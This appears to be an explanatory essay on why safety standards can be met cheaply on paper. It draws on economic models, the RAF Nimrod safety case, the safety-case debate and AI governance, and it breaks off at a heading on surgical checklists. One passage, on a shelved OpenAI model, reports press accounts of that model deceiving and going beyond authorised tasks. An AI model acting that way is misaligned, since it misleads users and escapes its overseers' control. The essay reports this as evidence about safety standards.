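# Choosing safety standards that are hard to satisfy cheaply

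## What makes a safety standard cheap to satisfy

A safety standard is a requirement meant to keep some danger within acceptable limits. Legislatures, regulators, industry bodies, large customers and companies themselves write standards for aircraft, food, factories and, in the last few years, AI models. An organisation passes a standard by producing the proof it requires, such as a certificate, a test result, a written plan or an installed device. Passing and being safe often go together, but when an organisation passes without being safe, a common reason is that producing the proof costs far less than reducing the danger.

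Suppose a regulator wants to stop a company from releasing products before their safety tests are finished. It could require the company to have a policy on such releases, but a lawyer can write one in an afternoon, and releases can go on exactly as before. It could instead require the company to show that no product with unfinished tests can be released without the consent of a second team that does not report to the product's managers. To satisfy this rule, the company has to staff the team, give it the power to refuse, build a release process that requires its approval, and let someone try to bypass that process. A team whose bonuses depend on the launch date may still consent to everything, but even the easiest way to satisfy the rule includes some of what the regulator wanted.

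The policy is a *documentary measure*, a step that an organisation can show on paper whether or not it reduces the danger. A *substantive measure*, such as a redesign, a working safeguard or a halted release, reduces the danger itself. *Cheap compliance* is passing a standard with much less money or effort than achieving its purpose would take. Documents can still help reduce danger, as when a hazard analysis leads engineers to a fault that they then fix. But an inspector who sees only the analysis may not be able to tell it from one that somebody copied from last year's file.

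In the release example, part of the danger comes from how the company works: managers earn bonuses for launching on time, the testers report to those managers, and a rival is a month behind. This is *structural risk*, danger that comes from how an organisation or industry is arranged (incentives, who decides, who checks, competition) and that remains when every listed control is in place. Some writers on AI governance use the term more broadly. *Thinking About Risks From AI* (Zwetsloot and Dafoe, 2019) covers harms that fit neither deliberate misuse nor accident, such as the destabilising effect AI might have on nuclear deterrence. Those harms come from the structure of whole societies and of relations between states, which a standard for a single company can do little about.

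### The cost of passing and the cost of achieving

A small model makes the company's choice explicit. Let D be the cost of the documentary measure, S the cost of the substantive one, p the chance that somebody detects the difference, and F the penalty if they do. A company that cares only about cost prefers the document whenever

D + pF < S.

A company has a financial reason to build the working safeguard, rather than only write the document, if the penalty exceeds (S − D)/p, where S is the cost of the safeguard, D is the cost of the document and p is the chance of detection. Suppose, with invented figures, that the document costs $0.5 million and the safeguard costs $20 million. The penalty must exceed $19.5 million if detection is certain, and $195 million if the chance of detection is 10%. Legislators seldom set fines that high. SB 53, California's 2025 law on the most capable AI models,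 caps them at $1 million per violation. Lost customers, lawsuits and withdrawn licences also count as penalties, and for some companies they will make up much the larger part of the total.

A standard-setter can do three things here. The first is to narrow the gap between the cost of passing and the cost of achieving the standard's aim. If the rule is written so that the cheapest way to pass costs $15 million, a penalty of just over $50 million is enough even at 10% detection. Making the safeguard cheaper also narrows the gap, and it doesn't depend on catching anyone. The second is to improve detection. Raising the chance of being caught from 10% to 50% lowers the necessary penalty in the original example from $195 million to $39 million. The third is to raise the penalty, which is easy to write into a statute but is limited by what a company can pay and what a court is willing to impose.

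The model assumes that safety is purely a cost to the company, which is often wrong. In *Management-Based Regulation*, a study of rules that require firms to plan for risk, Coglianese and Lazer (2003) separated the decision to make a plan from the decision to carry it out. Some firms would profit from acting on a plan but would never make one unless required to, so for them a duty to plan is enough. Massachusetts relied on this in its Toxics Use Reduction Act, which requires heavy users of toxic chemicals to look for ways to use less but not to act on what they find. In one survey, about 80% of facilities reported carrying out at least some of the projects they had identified. Carrying out some projects is a modest threshold, and the facilities were reporting on themselves, but the share is still higher than a pure cost model would predict.

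Coglianese and Lazer think it is more common for a firm to lose money both by planning and by acting, so a regulator has to enforce both. Enforcing action alone can backfire. In their example, a firm sees a 10% chance that studying its own processes will reveal a way to save $1 million, which makes the study worth up to $100,000. If there is also a 10% chance that the study will reveal a change that benefits only the public, and the regulator will force the firm to make that change at a cost of $2 million, the study's expected value falls to minus $100,000 and the firm does better not to do it. A heavy penalty for ignoring known dangers may therefore discourage firms from looking for them, unless they also have a duty to investigate that somebody can check.

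### Three kinds of standard

Rules differ in which part of an organisation's work they fix, and this affects what cheap compliance looks like. A *prescriptive standard*, which Coglianese and Lazer call "technology-based", names the specific measure to take, such as fitting a particular filter or following set steps. It works best where firms are similar and their technology changes slowly, because one well-chosen measure will then suit nearly all of them. The cheap way to pass is to install the named measure and do nothing more. A factory with the required filter has little reason to look for ways to use less of the chemical the filter captures. Where the measure is something people do, such as reading out a list, passing can take even less effort, since the record looks the same whether they did it carefully or not at all.

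A *performance standard* sets a required result, usually measured by a test, and leaves the method open. Economists tend to like these rules because each firm can find its own cheapest way to reach the result. The rules depend on someone being able to measure the result, or a close stand-in for it, at reasonable cost. A firm can then comply cheaply by improving the measurement instead of the thing measured, either by tuning a product to the test conditions or by choosing a favourable sample. For some dangers there is hardly anything to measure. For example, a chemical plant might go ten years without an explosion because it is safe or because it has been lucky.

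A *management-based standard* requires an organisation to write and follow its own plan for managing risk. Coglianese and Lazer see the strongest case for it where results are too hard to measure for a regulator to require them, and firms are too varied for it to prescribe one method. Their main example is Hazard Analysis and Critical Control Points (HACCP), which the US Department of Agriculture imposed on meat and poultry plants in the late 1990s. Until then, inspectors had relied on looking at carcasses and smelling them, which does not reveal bacteria. Under HACCP, a plant maps its production line, lists what could go wrong at each stage, picks the points where it can control those hazards, sets a limit for each point, and records whether it stays within them.

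Letting a plant write its own safety plan is appealing because the people who run the plant know its line better than any inspector. But they can leave out hazards that only they can see, and they have the most reason to do so when those hazards are expensive to fix.

The early American record partly supports this. In 2000–01 the Department of Agriculture reviewed 47 plants in depth and found significant violations in 44. In 42 cases this was because the hazard analysis was incomplete. The department had inspectors in every plant, but they could judge only whether a plant was following its plan, not whether the plan was adequate. Two of the largest inspection offices expected to need up to five more years to review all the plans in their areas. The Food and Drug Administration, which oversees seafood, visited fish processors once a year. In about half of those visits, the production line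 it had chosen to inspect was not running, so the inspector reviewed the paperwork instead.

Over the same period, the prevalence of *Salmonella* in inspected meat fell by about 10 to 60%, depending on the product, even though most plans were defective. An incomplete plan may still improve a plant's habits. Or the planning rule may explain only part of the drop, since the department had also added performance standards that limited *Salmonella* and *E. coli*. The figures cannot separate these explanations because they compare before with after and control for nothing else, as Coglianese and Lazer acknowledge. Still, the figures make it hard to maintain that a standard with poor paper compliance must be failing.

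In the AI industry's main safety documents, the organisation that creates the danger also writes most of the description, so these documents are more like a meat plant's hazard plan than a limit on exhaust fumes. A *frontier safety framework* is an AI company's published rules for assessing and reducing severe risks from its most capable models. It typically sets *capability thresholds*, which are levels of dangerous ability that trigger further safeguards, and makes an *if-then commitment* for each: if a model reaches the threshold, named safeguards will be in place or work will stop. The company also publishes a *system card* with each model, reporting its tests, risks and safeguards. A *safety case* is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Aviation and other older industries also use safety cases.

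A rule that lets firms plan for themselves can be too vague or too detailed. The Massachusetts regulations require "a good faith and reasonable effort" to identify options, and an inspector would probably struggle to fail anyone on that wording without seeming arbitrary. The Environmental Protection Agency's rule on chemical accidents lists eight matters that a plant's operating procedures must cover, from initial startup to equipment inspections. Compliance with this list is much easier to check, but it is also easier for a plant to pass by writing eight headings. Each further detail also takes away some of the flexibility that was the reason for letting firms make their own plans.

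### Effort moves to what is measured

Cheap compliance does not require bad faith. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, a paper in economic theory, showed how it can follow from an ordinary division of attention. They began with the dispute over paying teachers by their pupils' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder. Opponents expected them to drop whatever the tests did not cover, such as curiosity and clear writing. (In 1989 a teacher in Greenville, South Carolina, was caught giving her pupils the answers.)

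In the model, a worker (the "agent") divides effort between two tasks for an employer (the "principal"). Only one task can be measured, and the employer pays a fixed wage plus a bonus proportional to the measurement. The worker's discomfort depends only on total effort, so an hour on one task makes an hour on the other more tiring. Holmstrom and Milgrom also assume that workers will do some work without a bonus and will divide it as the employer asks. Their example is a building contractor who can finish on time, which is measurable, and take care over details, which is not. If the job is worthless without any care, the best bonus for punctuality is zero, even when the contractor does not mind financial risk.

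In a made-up example, the value of a contractor's job is care multiplied by speed. On a fixed wage, the contractor splits ten units of effort evenly between the two and produces a value of 5 × 5 = 25. A bonus for speed raises total effort to twelve units, but the contractor puts all of it into speed because care earns no bonus. The measured score, speed, rises from 5 to 12, while the value of the job falls to 0 × 12 = 0.

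The result depends on the tasks competing with each other. Where the best arrangement involves some effort on both tasks, Holmstrom and Milgrom derive the best bonus rate α for the measured one as

α = (B₁ − B₂C₁₂/C₂₂) / (1 + rσ²(C₁₁ − C₁₂²/C₂₂)).

Here B₁ and B₂ are the value to the employer of a little more effort on the measured and the unmeasured task, r is the worker's dislike of risk, and σ² is the noise in the measurement. The C terms describe how quickly effort becomes burdensome. The important one is C₁₂, which is positive when work on one task makes the other harder and negative when it makes the other easier. The best bonus is larger when C₁₂ is negative and smaller when it is positive, and if the unmeasured task is valuable enough, a positive C₁₂ means the bonus should be zero or even negative. For a measured safety requirement, it therefore matters whether meeting it helps people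 with the rest of their safety work or takes time away from it. A test that forces engineers to build good monitoring tools probably helps, while a forty-page form that they fill in before each release probably does not.

Holmstrom and Milgrom's remedy is to give the easily measured tasks to one worker, with strong incentives, and the others to someone on a fixed wage. Applied to safety, this would mean that one group produces the required test scores and another looks for dangers outside the tests. This is an extrapolation from a theorem about pay, and a company is not a single worker. The remedy also assumes that people do some unmeasured work unprompted, which may not hold for a company under competitive pressure. Without that assumption, the fixed wage loses its advantage.

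### Following the rule and missing the goal

Sociologists who study organisations call similar problems *decoupling*, and they distinguish two kinds. In policy–practice decoupling, an organisation adopts a rule but does not follow it, as when an employer sets up a discrimination complaints office that settles nothing. In means–ends decoupling, the organisation follows the rule but does not get the intended result. Bromley and Powell drew this distinction in 2012 and argued that researchers had spent decades on the first kind while neglecting the second. In the release example, a company that ships without asking the second team shows policy–practice decoupling. If the second team conscientiously reviews every release, but the tests it reviews cannot detect the fault that matters, that is means–ends decoupling.

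Better detection closes only the gap between policy and practice. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) describe six separate ways for states to check one another's compliance with rules on large AI systems, from security features in chips to whistleblower programmes. They add that even if inspectors can prove that a developer trained a model with less than a set amount of computation, or that the model scored below a set level on a risk test, somebody still has to establish separately that the rule addresses the danger.

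Wijen (2014), in *Means versus Ends in Opaque Institutional Fields*, made the stronger claim that closing the gap between a standard's rules and what firms do can widen the gap between what firms do and the standard's goals. He studied voluntary sustainability standards such as Fairtrade in "opaque" fields, where outsiders can hardly see what firms do or trace its effects. In such a field, some firms will cheat and others will not know what to do. Standard-setters respond with concrete, uniform rules, strong rewards and sanctions, and a set of best practices for everyone. These measures raise compliance, but a uniform rule addresses only one visible part of a complex problem, fits some places badly, and prevents people who know a better local solution from using it.

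Wijen's main example is the ban on child labour. Critics of Fairtrade reported that small farmers said enforcing the ban could reduce family income and, as a result, their children's chances of going to school. He suggests that in a very poor region, limiting working hours and requiring employers to provide schooling might help children more than a flat ban. More generally, he recommends that standard-setters trace a rule's side effects before imposing it, train adopters in its purpose, and keep a short list of universal principles, with rules under them tailored to different settings. He expects these steps to reduce the trade-off but not remove it.

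Wijen's paper is conceptual and does not compare a strict standard with a loose one in similar conditions, as a proper test would. The evidence he cites on whether sustainability standards work is mixed, with some studies finding benefits, some modest effects, and some no benefit or even harm. Results would be mixed if strictness sometimes defeats its purpose, but also if enforcement is weak or if the worst performers are the keenest to get a label. The Fairtrade examples come from critics of the scheme and describe risks more than measured outcomes. *Is Decoupling Becoming Decoupled from Institutional Theory?* (Haack and Schoeneborn, 2014) challenged the account on theoretical grounds. Decrinis's *Means versus Ends in Business Ethics* has since extended it to corporate ethics programmes, but this does not test it.

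Wijen also limits the claim. He expects little conflict where practices and results are visible, as in athletics, where strict drug tests need not get in the way of fair play. This seems right, and suggests the trade-off is mainly a problem when people who do not know which means work write uniform rules about means. The consent rule is also uniform, but it fixes who must agree to a release and leaves the choice of tests open, so the second team can change its mind as it learns. It would probably suffer less from the problem than a mandatory list of tests. The softer remedies also have a weakness. Training people to share a standard's goals helps with those who are willing, but the company in the cost model is looking for the cheapest way to comply and would ask for discretion.

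### When AI does the paperwork

The cost of producing a document, which the discussion so far has treated as fixed, is falling. In *Automated Compliance and the Regulation of AI*, O'Keefe and Frazier (2026) distinguish administrative costs of compliance, such as producing the required paperwork, from substantive ones, such as re-engineering a product. They argue that AI agents will take over much of the computer-based work of compliance, including following changes in the law, turning them into internal procedures, filing transparency reports, training staff and corresponding with regulators. Other requirements are harder to automate. AI agents that work only through computers cannot guard a data centre, some safety testing requires people by design, and automation cannot shorten a mandatory six-month wait before a developer distributes a model. The legal scholar Paul Ohm expects compliance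 costs to fall close to zero, but O'Keefe and Frazier think the part that resists automation will be larger than he expects.

One proposal for making regulation affordable is the "automatability trigger", a clause under which a law takes effect only once software can handle compliance cheaply. In the proposal's example, a ban on exporting certain models that could help a novice to engineer a pathogen would begin only when an automated system can identify the covered models with false positive and false negative rates of at most 1% each, for at most $10,000 per evaluation. Its proponents concede that the dangerous ability might arrive before the software does, in which case the law would come too late.

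When a standard rests on documents, cheaper paperwork raises the necessary penalty, an effect that O'Keefe and Frazier do not dwell on. The increase is small for a policy that already cost only $0.5 million. Making it free raises the necessary penalty at 10% detection from $195 million to $200 million. The increase is much larger for documents that used to be expensive. Suppose a convincing safety case took $8 million of engineers' time, and the working safeguard still cost $20 million. The penalty then had to exceed $120 million. If an AI system can write an equally convincing safety case for $50,000, without anyone having studied the machine, the penalty must exceed $199.5 million. A demanding document was valuable partly because nobody could write it without doing certain work, so a reader could take it as evidence of that work, but this evidence gets weaker as the writing gets cheaper.

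But AI can also lower the cost of substantive measures, since O'Keefe and Frazier's list of automatable tasks includes attacking a model to find its flaws, running safety evaluations and parts of cybersecurity. If the safeguard's cost fell from $20 million to $6 million, the necessary penalty would drop to about $60 million, even with a nearly free safety case. Regulators could use the same tools, perhaps to clear backlogs like the meat inspectors' five years of unread plans. Which effect is larger will vary by standard, and nobody seems to have measured it yet.

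The more delicate proposal is to treat the use of approved compliance software as evidence of compliance, perhaps with fewer inspections or a legal presumption in the firm's favour. O'Keefe and Frazier would deny this protection to firms that feed the software incomplete information or manipulate it, and they want the software to resist such attempts. The proposal depends on whether a regulator can detect them, because a firm that learns to manipulate the software lowers both the cost of its compliance document and its chance of being caught. Requirements that take up people's time or impose a waiting period are less vulnerable to this. The consent rule is one of these requirements only if the members of the second team examine a release themselves before they approve it.

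## The safety case for the RAF's Nimrod aircraft

In September 2006 a Nimrod, a patrol aircraft of Britain's Royal Air Force (RAF), caught fire over Afghanistan and exploded, killing all 14 people on board. The year before, the Ministry of Defence had finished a safety case for the Nimrod that had taken nearly four years and covered the fault that most probably caused the fire.

### The fire

On 2 September 2006 the aircraft, XV230, refuelled from a tanker over Helmand Province. About 90 seconds after refuelling ended, the crew received almost simultaneous warnings of fire in the bomb bay and of smoke or hydraulic mist in the elevator bay. The cabin lost pressure within a minute. The pilots turned towards Kandahar and sent a distress call, but six minutes after the first warning a Harrier pilot saw XV230 explode at about 3,000 feet. This account comes from *Leadership & Culture, Principles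 & Professionalism, Simplicity & Safety* (2013), a speech by Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the official inquiry. (Aerossurance's *Loss of RAF Nimrod MR2 XV230 and the Haddon-Cave Review* puts eleven minutes between the refuelling and the first warning.) The crew had no chance of controlling the fire because it was in a part of the lower fuselage that they could not reach and that had no automatic extinguishers.

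The Nimrod's cross-feed duct carried hot air from one engine to another so that the crew could shut engines down and restart them in flight. According to a Society of Petroleum Engineers summary of the case, the duct ran close to fuel pipes and through the bottom of a bay beside the No. 7 fuel tank. It could reach about 400 degrees. The manufacturer had fitted it in about 1969, added a second hot duct for a cooling system in about 1979, and installed permanent equipment for air-to-air refuelling in about 1989. Most of the wreckage disappeared before anyone could examine it, so the source of the fuel had to be inferred. Haddon-Cave thought the most likely source was an overflow during refuelling, followed by a leaking coupling.

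AINonline (2008) reported that after the crash the RAF suspended air-to-air refuelling of its Nimrods and stopped using some of their hot-air systems. The RAF could have taken these substantive measures earlier, but presumably patrols would have been shorter and crews would have lost whatever the hot-air systems did for them.

### What the document had to contain

British military regulations began to require safety cases for aircraft in September 2002. To write one, engineers list the ways the aircraft could kill people, judge how likely and how severe each one is, state what controls it, and supply evidence that the control works. A hazard stays "open" until somebody has done this. Guidance from the Ministry of Defence (2007) allows factual, historical and analytical evidence, test results and expert judgement, as long as people can trace the evidence later. A safety case can also conclude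 that the system is not safe enough, and the Ministry's online guidance covers what to do then.

An honest safety case for the hot duct would have been short. It would have needed to show that leaking fuel would not catch fire on the duct. An engineer could argue that fuel cannot get into the bay, that the duct has no exposed surface hot enough to ignite it, or that an extinguisher will put the fire out. None of these arguments would have held for the Nimrod, which had a history of fuel leaks, an exposed section of hot pipe, and no extinguisher in the bay.

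### How the ministry got its safety case

BAE Systems, the successor to the firms that had built the Nimrod, wrote the first two phases of the safety case. The ministry's Nimrod project team did the third, and QinetiQ, a defence technology company, acted as independent adviser. The work lasted from April 2001 to March 2005 and cost over £400,000, according to a passage from the inquiry's report, *The Nimrod Review* (2009), quoted in Pennington's *Normalisation of Deviance*. Most of what follows comes from the report's executive summary, which appears in full in Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod XV230*.

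BAE Systems left 40% of the hazards "Open" and 30% "Unclassified". Some were in both groups, including H73, the fire hazard from the duct. For many of the open hazards, the company only vaguely recommended further work. At handover meetings in 2004, its staff gave the impression that they had finished the task and deliberately did not disclose how much remained open. The project team had put a relatively junior person in charge and did not read the reports carefully. QinetiQ sent a poorly briefed representative to the critical meeting and later signed off the work without reading any of the reports.

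The project team then had to settle the hazards that BAE Systems had left open. It rated H73 "Tolerable". Clifford-Marsh reported for Army Technology that George Baber, who led the team, later said it had graded an explosion in the bay as "improbable" and that a higher grade would have required further action. In November 2004, four months before the safety case was complete, a hot-air duct of the same kind had burst on another Nimrod, XV227, but nobody worked out what this meant for the rest of the fleet.

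BAE Systems' *Statement in response to Haddon-Cave Report into loss of Nimrod XV230* (2009) accepted full responsibility for failings in how the company had applied its own procedures, and apologised for them.

Anyone who read the Nimrod reports would have seen that four in ten hazards were open, whereas a meat inspector reading an incomplete hazard plan has to know what is missing from it. In terms of the cost model, detection required little effort, perhaps a few days of one engineer's time, but its probability was still close to zero because the people responsible for reading the reports did not read them.

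### Why nobody caught it

In *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* (2017), a speech to the nuclear industry, Haddon-Cave listed twelve faults he had found in military safety cases generally. The safety cases were too long, hard to understand and too expensive for the risks they dealt with, and they gave trivial hazards as much attention as catastrophic ones. For old aircraft, they were often "archaeology", collections of decades-old design papers that ignored the effects of age. Outside consultants routinely wrote them without involving the crews and mechanics who knew the aircraft best, and sometimes without having seen it. The writers aimed to satisfy a regulation and to show that the aircraft was safe, instead of asking what might make it unsafe. Auditors checked the process and not the substance, and the finished documents went unused.

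The inquiry stressed above all that nearly everyone involved assumed the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years. That record is weaker evidence than it seems. If the fleet had a 3% chance of a fatal fire each year, to use an invented figure, it would still have had a 40% chance of going 30 years without one. The aircraft and its use had also changed over that time. The permanent refuelling equipment dated only from about 1989, and from the late 1990s the RAF flew the fleet much harder, over Kosovo, Afghanistan and Iraq. At the same 3% annual risk, the fleet would have had about a 69% chance of avoiding a fatal fire in the 12 years between the new equipment and the start of the safety case.

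The assumption that the aircraft was safe also affected how people read an unfinished entry. Someone who is sure of an aircraft will see an open hazard as a gap in the paperwork, to be closed with whatever rating allows the work to end, rather than as a possible reason to stop flying. Fuel leaks had already become routine in much the same way in the 1970s and 1980s. Haddon-Cave called this "normalisation of deviance", a phrase the sociologist Diane Vaughan coined to describe NASA's acceptance of faulty seals before the loss of the space shuttle Challenger.

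Outsourcing the safety case separated its writers from the people who knew the aircraft. No engineers or aircrew at RAF Kinloss, the Nimrod's home base, helped draw it up, and very few knew it existed. Outsourcing also made the checks depend on one another. If three people read a report independently and each has a 50% chance of missing a serious gap, all three will miss it one time in eight. If the second and third sign because the first has signed, the chance of missing it stays at one in two, even though three people have signed. Human Factors 101's *A failure of leadership, culture and priorities* repeats the inquiry's statement that the ministry "outsourced its thinking".

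An audit that examined the content might have broken this chain. Haddon-Cave cites a former railway inspector who told Lord Cullen's earlier inquiry into the Ladbroke Grove rail crash in London that auditors tended to "chase paper trails" and seldom asked whether the safety case itself was adequate. Food inspectors have made the same mistake. Pennington, who chaired the inquiry into a 2005 *E. coli* outbreak in South Wales (157 cases, one death), compares the Nimrod document with the hazard plan of the butcher responsible. The plan made physically impossible claims about how fast meat would cool and did not cover bought-in products, the source of the outbreak. The inspectors who visited the shop noticed neither problem.

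All this happened while the ministry was under heavy pressure to save money. According to *The Nimrod Review*, the organisation that supported aircraft in service had a "strategic goal" of cutting its costs by 20% in five years. Human Factors 101 notes that it ran more than 900 cost-saving initiatives. A former senior officer told the inquiry that people who wanted promotion once had to be on top of airworthiness, but by 2004 they had to be on top of their budget. A hazard log has no place to record this kind of structural risk. The coroner accused the ministry of a "cavalier approach to safety", but Haddon-Cave called the remark unjustified because the fundamental problems were structure, culture and procedure, not indifference.

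### From safety case to risk case

Haddon-Cave wanted to keep safety cases, which he still considers invaluable when people use them properly. He recommended that the armed services and their regulator write them in-house, with a major role for aircrew and mechanics, and maintain one short case for each type of aircraft throughout its life. He also wanted the cases to be accessible, proportionate, easy to understand and "document-lite", and to be renamed "risk cases" to remind people to manage risk and not assume safety. The government accepted almost all of his 84 recommendations, and a new regulator, the Military Aviation Authority, started in April 2010.

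By itself, the new name would change only the paperwork, since anybody could reprint the old document under it. Changing the conclusion that authors have to defend is more useful. John McDermid and Tim Kelly of the University of York, whose views Haddon-Cave shared, advise authors to argue that "the risks are controlled", not that "the system is safe", and to show where more work is needed. An author who follows this advice can report an unsolved hazard without failing at the task.

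Writing the case in-house is the expensive part, because the ministry has to employ engineers who can do it, and it had spent years cutting such posts. It was used to paying for documents, though, and consultancy fees for a second Nimrod safety case came to more than £3 million, according to Human Factors 101. If the regulator owned the case, as Haddon-Cave proposed, it would not be in a good position to challenge the argument, so somebody else would have to.

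It is hard to tell whether British military flying became safer as a result. Aerossurance reports that in 2016 a routine inspection of the RAF's Sentry radar aircraft found serious wiring problems, and the RAF effectively grounded all six. As with XV230 ten years earlier, a fire risk had built up unnoticed in an ageing fleet, but this time an inspector found it before anyone died.

### Can an argument for safety be trusted?

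Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT who advised the US commission on the Deepwater Horizon oil spill, doubts that better drafting would solve the problem. After the spill, many people proposed safety cases for American offshore drilling. She opposed the idea in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (Leveson 2011) and later summarised her reasons on a mailing list for safety engineers (Leveson 2014).

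Her first reason is confirmation bias, people's tendency to look for evidence that supports what they already believe. An engineer asked to argue that a system is safe will collect reasons why it is, and is likely to stop when the argument looks complete. A reviewer who receives this well-organised argument is prone to the same bias and tends to check whether each step follows, but a hazard the author never thought of does not appear in any step. *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (2025) points out that her criticisms echo Haddon-Cave's. Hobbs (2015), in *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments*, reports research suggesting that a safety case free of this bias is extremely difficult, perhaps impossible, to produce.

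Not everyone in the field accepts this. In *Contextualizing & Confirmation Bias*, posted to the same mailing list, an engineer wrote that the assessors he knew worked the same way with or without a safety-case regime, and that companies submitted the same arguments for the same equipment either way. He saw no sign of systematic bias. But this is one person's experience, and a bias that affected both kinds of assessment equally would be hard to notice by comparing them.

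Leveson's second reason is that regulators would need more expertise and staff than they are likely to get. If companies can choose their own form of argument, the regulator needs people who can judge any form. Norway had about 100 people, all with postgraduate-level training, overseeing 105 offshore installations, while the United States had about 60 inspectors for 3,500. She also reports that some of the American companies that favoured safety cases hoped to use them to escape strict procedural rules and save money on hazard analysis.

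She prefers prescriptive rules that draw on past accidents. Her best example is SUBSAFE, the US Navy's safety programme for submarines. In testimony on MIT Energy Initiative's *Risk management in the oil and gas industry*, she said that the navy had lost a submarine every two or three years before 1963 and none in the 48 years since it created the programme. (It did lose the USS Scorpion in 1968, but it had not certified that submarine under SUBSAFE.)

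The US Chemical Safety Board has published a reply to Leveson by Peter Wilkinson, a consultant on its Deepwater Horizon investigation. The reply has the same title as Leveson's paper, *The use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation*. Wilkinson agrees that confirmation bias is a real problem, but thinks the remedy is a strong regulator that rigorously challenges the safety case, which Britain and Australia try to provide offshore. He thinks Leveson relies too much on the Nimrod safety case, a badly flawed example of the method, and that submarines are a poor comparison. One navy runs a few similar classes of submarine, while many companies run rigs that are nearly all different, so uniform rules suit the navy much better. Wilkinson is not neutral, since he helped develop the British offshore regime after the Piper Alpha platform exploded in 1988 and killed 167 people.

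Wilkinson also disputes Leveson's claim that some industries with safety cases, such as offshore oil, had much higher accident rates. He found no source for it and says that the published North Sea figures do not support it. But those figures cannot show that safety cases work either. They start in the late 1990s, several years after the safety case regime began, so they do not allow a before-and-after comparison. Major disasters are too rare to form a trend. There is plenty of data on working time lost to injuries, but it does not track the risk of an explosion, because measures such as handrails and hard hats prevent many injuries without preventing blowouts.

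Wilkinson and Leveson disagree less than they first seem to. Wilkinson defends safety cases that an able and well-paid regulator challenges, and Leveson's staffing figures are a reason to expect that the United States would have had safety cases without such a regulator. They could both say that nobody did the regulator's job on the Nimrod. Neither has shown which system is safer where the regulator is good.

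The research is of limited help. Wilkinson's best evidence is a 2003 literature review by the consultancy Vectra on the perceived benefits and disadvantages of the British regime. It found good support for the view that safety cases help organisations identify and control hazards better, partly because some had never before examined their operations so systematically. Views on safety culture were mixed, and some companies doubted that the benefits justified the cost, which in one or two instances could apparently make it uneconomic to continue operating. These perceptions are some evidence, but much weaker evidence than a measured fall in accidents would be.

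Habli, Alexander and Hawkins, who work on safety cases, note that proponents have claimed many benefits, and accept that some objections, including confirmation bias, are credible. Andrew Rae, a safety researcher at York who took part in the mailing-list discussion, suspected that experiments could not settle which form of regulation works best, because countries and industries differ in too many other ways. He proposed smaller questions, such as which errors reviewers miss and whether telling them beforehand that a system is probably safe makes them miss more. Experiments on these questions would be fairly cheap and would test the mechanism that seems to have failed on the Nimrod.

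### OpenAI's safety cases and the model it shelved

Leveson's alternative is hard to apply to the most capable AI models because rules based on past accidents need a long record of accidents with similar machines. This is a fair reason to try safety cases in AI despite the thin evidence. OpenAI said in *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) that it had introduced safety cases. It also requires a review before a model moves from research to internal use, and another before release.

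The staging is an improvement on the Nimrod's safety case, which came about 30 years after the aircraft was designed, when changing anything was expensive. Reviewing a model before staff use it is also important, because it can do damage inside a company before any customer sees it. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet the company's legal duties, covers internal use in only some cases.

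The nonprofit that oversees OpenAI has a Safety and Security Committee, which can demand further safeguards and halt a release. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign that scrutinises OpenAI's restructuring, cites court testimony by the committee's chair, Zico Kolter, that the committee had twice formally asked for a model to be delayed and had often requested more information before its final review. Little seems to be public about who drafts a safety case at OpenAI, whether anyone has the job of attacking it, and whether the people who approve it read the evidence or a summary. These details decided the Nimrod case, even though the project team and QinetiQ could both have refused to sign.

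In September 2026, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October. Its safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short of company standards in alignment tests, which examine whether a model behaves as its developer intends (Reuters, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, September 2026). The Wall Street Journal had reported problems with deception and with staying within authorised tasks.

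Halting a release is a substantive measure that a company cannot imitate by writing a policy. The episode therefore settles the simplest doubt about internal standards, whether a company will ever let one hold up a launch. It is also consistent with OpenAI's statement that its stricter requirements are slowing releases in general.

The decision is weaker evidence of what OpenAI would do in a harder case. A model that deceives its users and exceeds its instructions is a worse product as well as a more dangerous one, so OpenAI had both commercial and safety reasons to hold it back. The delay was also short. *AI #195* (Zvi Mowshowitz, November 2026) notes that a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out in November, so customers waited perhaps a month or two longer than planned. OpenAI set the standard, ran the tests and made the decision, and outsiders cannot tell how far below the standard the model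 fell or whether earlier models came close to it. The decision, as reported, rested on test results, so it does not show that a reviewer at OpenAI has ever stopped a model because of a flaw in the argument of its safety case. A refusal to release a model that customers wanted and that behaved well in ordinary use, with no replacement nearly ready, would be much better evidence.

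## The surgical checklist in Ontario's hospitals

The people responsible for the Nimrod's safety case did not read it properly, and an obvious remedy is to shorten such documents. The World Health Organization's surgical safety checklist has only 19 items, and the operating team goes through them aloud. In 2010 the Canadian province of Ontario began requiring its hospitals to report publicly how often they used a surgical checklist. Hospitals were soon reporting that they used one in at least 98% of operations, but a study of over 200,000 operations found no clear fall in deaths or complications.

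### Three pauses

The checklist is meant to keep a surgical team from operating on the wrong patient or the wrong side, leaving a sponge behind, forgetting the antibiotics, or being unprepared for heavy bleeding. The team has to stop three times. Before the anaesthetic, a nurse and an anaesthetist confirm the patient's identity and the operation, check for allergies, and make sure they are ready for blood loss. Just before the first cut, everyone in the room gives their name and role. The surgeon describes the critical steps and how long they should take, the others raise their concerns, and the team confirms that the patient received any necessary antibiotics within the past hour. Before the patient leaves the operating room, a nurse confirms the count of needles, sponges and instruments, and the team discusses the patient's recovery.

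Some checklist items catch an omission in time to fix it. Others are meant to get people talking, which Lucian Leape, a former surgeon and a pioneer of patient safety research, thinks is the checklist's real purpose. In PSNet's *In Conversation With… Lucian Leape, MD* (2015), he recalled being sure that he would one day operate on the wrong side of a patient. In 25 years, it never occurred to him that anyone else was responsible for preventing this. He hopes that people who have introduced themselves and heard the plan will feel responsible too. An auditor can check the patient's notes for the antibiotics, but not for whether a junior nurse would have dared to interrupt.

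### The eight-hospital study

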